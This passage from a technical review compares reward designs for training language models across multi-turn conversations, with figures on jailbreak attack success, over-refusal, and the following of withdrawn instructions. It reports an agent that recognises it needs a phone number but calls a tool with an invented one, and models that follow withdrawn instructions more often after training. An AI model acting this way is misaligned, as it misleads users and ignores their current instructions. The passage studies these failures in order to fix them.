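| Plus both kinds, with half the labels swapped | 84.9% | 24.2% | 32.0% |

After two stages of training, the model wrote a perfect record in 92% of turns when all the instruction types were familiar, yet it followed withdrawn instructions about twice as often as before training. When the test included unfamiliar types, the record was perfect only about half the time. Having the right information in the state wasn't enough until the training signal penalised the model for ignoring it.

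The last four rows use the same starting model and algorithm, so comparing them gives unusually direct evidence of how a reward's content affects the model. Rewarding obedience to current instructions made the model persist even more in following old ones. The rows don't use exactly the same number of pairs, but the swapped-label row shows that extra training alone has almost no effect.

Varshney and Yadav also gave the untrained model a correct list of current instructions at every turn, and it got 39.0% of whole conversations right. But when the list also included instructions that had been withdrawn, under a "do not follow" heading, the model followed those withdrawn instructions 38.0% of the time. A developer who puts a reward machine's state into the prompt should therefore word it carefully.

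Training lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of single-turn instruction following, from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the weights of the original and trained models recovered most of the loss, but raised the rate of following withdrawn instructions to 15.2%. The study concerns formatting, so it did not measure over-refusal.

#### The same gap in agents that use tools

*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in agents that call software tools. When a required value was missing, 95% of Qwen3-8B's responses identified the missing value in their reasoning, but only 65% asked the user for it. In one example, the model's reasoning concluded that it should ask for a phone number, but the model then called the tool with an invented one.

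They built about 30,000 training tasks by changing what the agent knows or can do. In different versions of a task, the agent may have everything it needs, need to ask the user, need to look something up, lack a suitable tool, or have already finished. When the task requires an action, a successful agent earns

0.8^(k−1) × (a penalty factor for unnecessary calls)

where k is the step at which it performs the action. It earns nothing if it acts before getting the required information, or if it handles the next step wrongly. This reward expresses a rule about order, "don't act until you have the information", which a reward based only on the latest exchange generally can't.

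Training on this reward alone improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multi-turn benchmark from 45.5% to 53.0%. But in a test where no tool was available, its rate of invented tool use rose from 59.8% to 62.2%. The 4B and 14B versions also got worse on that test. Adding a second training signal that scores individual tokens raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 55.2% and reduced its invented tool use to 56.1%.

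The agent doesn't seem to have learned to avoid inventing tool calls by declining every task, a form of over-refusal. Its accuracy improved from 66.4% to 72.4% on a benchmark that tests when to call a tool, when to ask and when to decline.

The choice of training tasks affected accuracy about as much as the reward did. With a pass-or-fail reward, switching from the original tasks to the new ones raised accuracy from 47.2% to 51.9%.

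### Which reply should get the credit?

A reward can rank every conversation correctly and still be difficult to learn from. Suppose a model gives nine good replies and one bad one, and the conversation gets a single low score. The algorithm can't determine from that score which reply to change, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

SaFeR-Steer has this problem even though its judge scores every turn, because Hu and colleagues combine the scores before updating the model. All the replies in a conversation therefore become more or less likely together. Over many conversations, the good replies will also appear in successful ones and the errors will average out, but this can take a lot of data. If the scores of all T turns vary independently with equal variance, estimating one reply's effect from the total takes about T times as many conversations as estimating it from that reply's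 own score.

The telescoping reward can help because it spreads the final score over the turns without changing the total. The algorithm can then credit each reply with only the rewards from its own turn onwards. If it counted only the reward at the same turn, a clarifying question would get no credit for the better answer it makes possible.

Even this leaves some ambiguity about which reply was at fault. If the model supplies part A at turn one and part B at turn five, the four-state machine gives +1 and then −3. The reply at turn one therefore gets a total credit of −2, although there was nothing wrong with it. Training must also include conversations in which the model supplies A and later declines B, which give the first reply a credit of +1.

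Rare failures are especially hard to learn from. GRPO learns by comparing a group of attempts at the same task. With five attempts per group and a 1% failure rate, only about 5% of groups contain both a failure and a success. With one failure in 10,000 attempts, only about 0.05% do. The other groups contain no information about how to avoid that failure, however well the reward describes it. Simulated users who deliberately provoke failures make mixed groups more common.

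#### Credit within a reply

TRACE assigns credit to the tokens of a single reply. It compares the original model with a copy whose ability to refuse has been removed. If the original gives a token in the safe reply a much higher probability than the copy does, that token probably matters for refusing. Let rⱼ be the difference between the two log-probabilities at token j. The credit for the token also includes the later differences:

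Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁

In "I cannot help", suppose "I" has a difference of 0.6, "cannot" has 1.0 and "help" has 0. With λ = 0.5, "I" gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.1, slightly more than "cannot", because it starts the refusal. Li and colleagues varied λ on Llama-3.1-8B while keeping the data and the two comparison models the same. The average attack success rate fell from 43.6% with λ = 0 to 27.1% with λ = 0.5, but it was 40.3% with λ = 0.9, where sharing credit too widely with earlier tokens removed most of the benefit.

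The second signal in StateAlign also scores tokens. It compares how well each token fits the actual situation with how well it would fit a paired one, such as a version of the task in which the missing value is available. Lu and colleagues describe two attempts that asked for a missing image identifier and completed the task. Every attempt in the group earned the same outcome reward, so that reward provided no training signal for GRPO. The token scores still favoured reasoning that recognised the identifier was missing and penalised a guess that it was already known.

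### Do these results test expressivity?

The table compares what each training signal uses with what it can express.

| Study | What the signal uses | How it combines scores | Requirements it can express | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues | Two complete conversations | One preference per pair | Any ranking of transcripts, and cyclic preferences | Teaching quality, sale price |
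| Zhu and colleagues | The full dialogue | Weighted sum over turns | Bans and history-dependent rules, if good turns may offset bad ones | Successful attacks, helpfulness, over-refusal |
| Hu and colleagues | The history and the current reply | Mixture of lowest and average score | The same, with an extra penalty for the worst reply | Safety by turn, helpfulness |
| Li and colleagues (TRACE) | One request and two replies, with no history | Weights on tokens | Faults visible in a single exchange | Successful attacks, general ability, over-refusal |
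| Varshney and Yadav | An exact record of instructions, and the reply | Preference between two replies | Standing instructions, including their withdrawal | Obedience to current and withdrawn instructions |
| Lu and colleagues | Available tools, the history and the correct actions | Outcome score plus token scores | Rules about the order of actions | Task accuracy, invented tool use |

TRACE substantially reduced multi-turn attacks even though its training signal is the least expressive in the table, so the signal that looks safest in theory doesn't necessarily produce the safest model. The studies use different models, tests and definitions of success, so their failure rates can't be compared directly. Most also changed the data, the scoring and the algorithm at the same time.

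The ablations described above are more informative, but they do not test expressivity directly. Zhu and colleagues varied how the reward combines turns, but the judge always read the full dialogue. Varshney and Yadav varied which mistakes the preference pairs contain, but the program always had a complete record of instructions. A direct test would have to vary only how much of the conversation the reward can use.

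Such an experiment could use two harmless code words in place of the dangerous information. The model knows both and may reveal either one on request, but never both in the same conversation. A program can detect the words exactly, so no judge is needed. Three copies of the same model would then train with the same algorithm and simulated users, and all three would read the whole transcript. Only the input to the reward would differ:

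- the latest exchange
- the latest exchange and a note of which words the model has revealed
- the whole transcript

According to the theory, with the mix of 1,000 users from the earlier example, the first reward can't rank the correct policy above both simpler policies (revealing either word to anyone, or always withholding the second), but the other two rewards can. If the models trained on those two still failed, the cause would have to be a problem with learning rather than with what the rewards can express.

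A second task, in which the model must never reveal a third code word, would serve as a control. The latest exchange is enough to show whether the model broke this rule, so all three rewards should work equally well. Each version would need several training runs, because random differences between runs could otherwise hide an effect of a few percentage points or be mistaken for one.

The researchers could then replace the program with a language-model judge. A judge that reads the whole transcript has more information but may also make more mistakes, as the safety classifiers did in Guo and colleagues' tests. To separate these effects, the researchers could also test a judge that reads the latest exchange plus an unrelated history as long as the real one. If that judge did worse than one that read only the latest exchange, the added length itself would be causing mistakes, and a short note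 of the relevant facts might work better than the full transcript.
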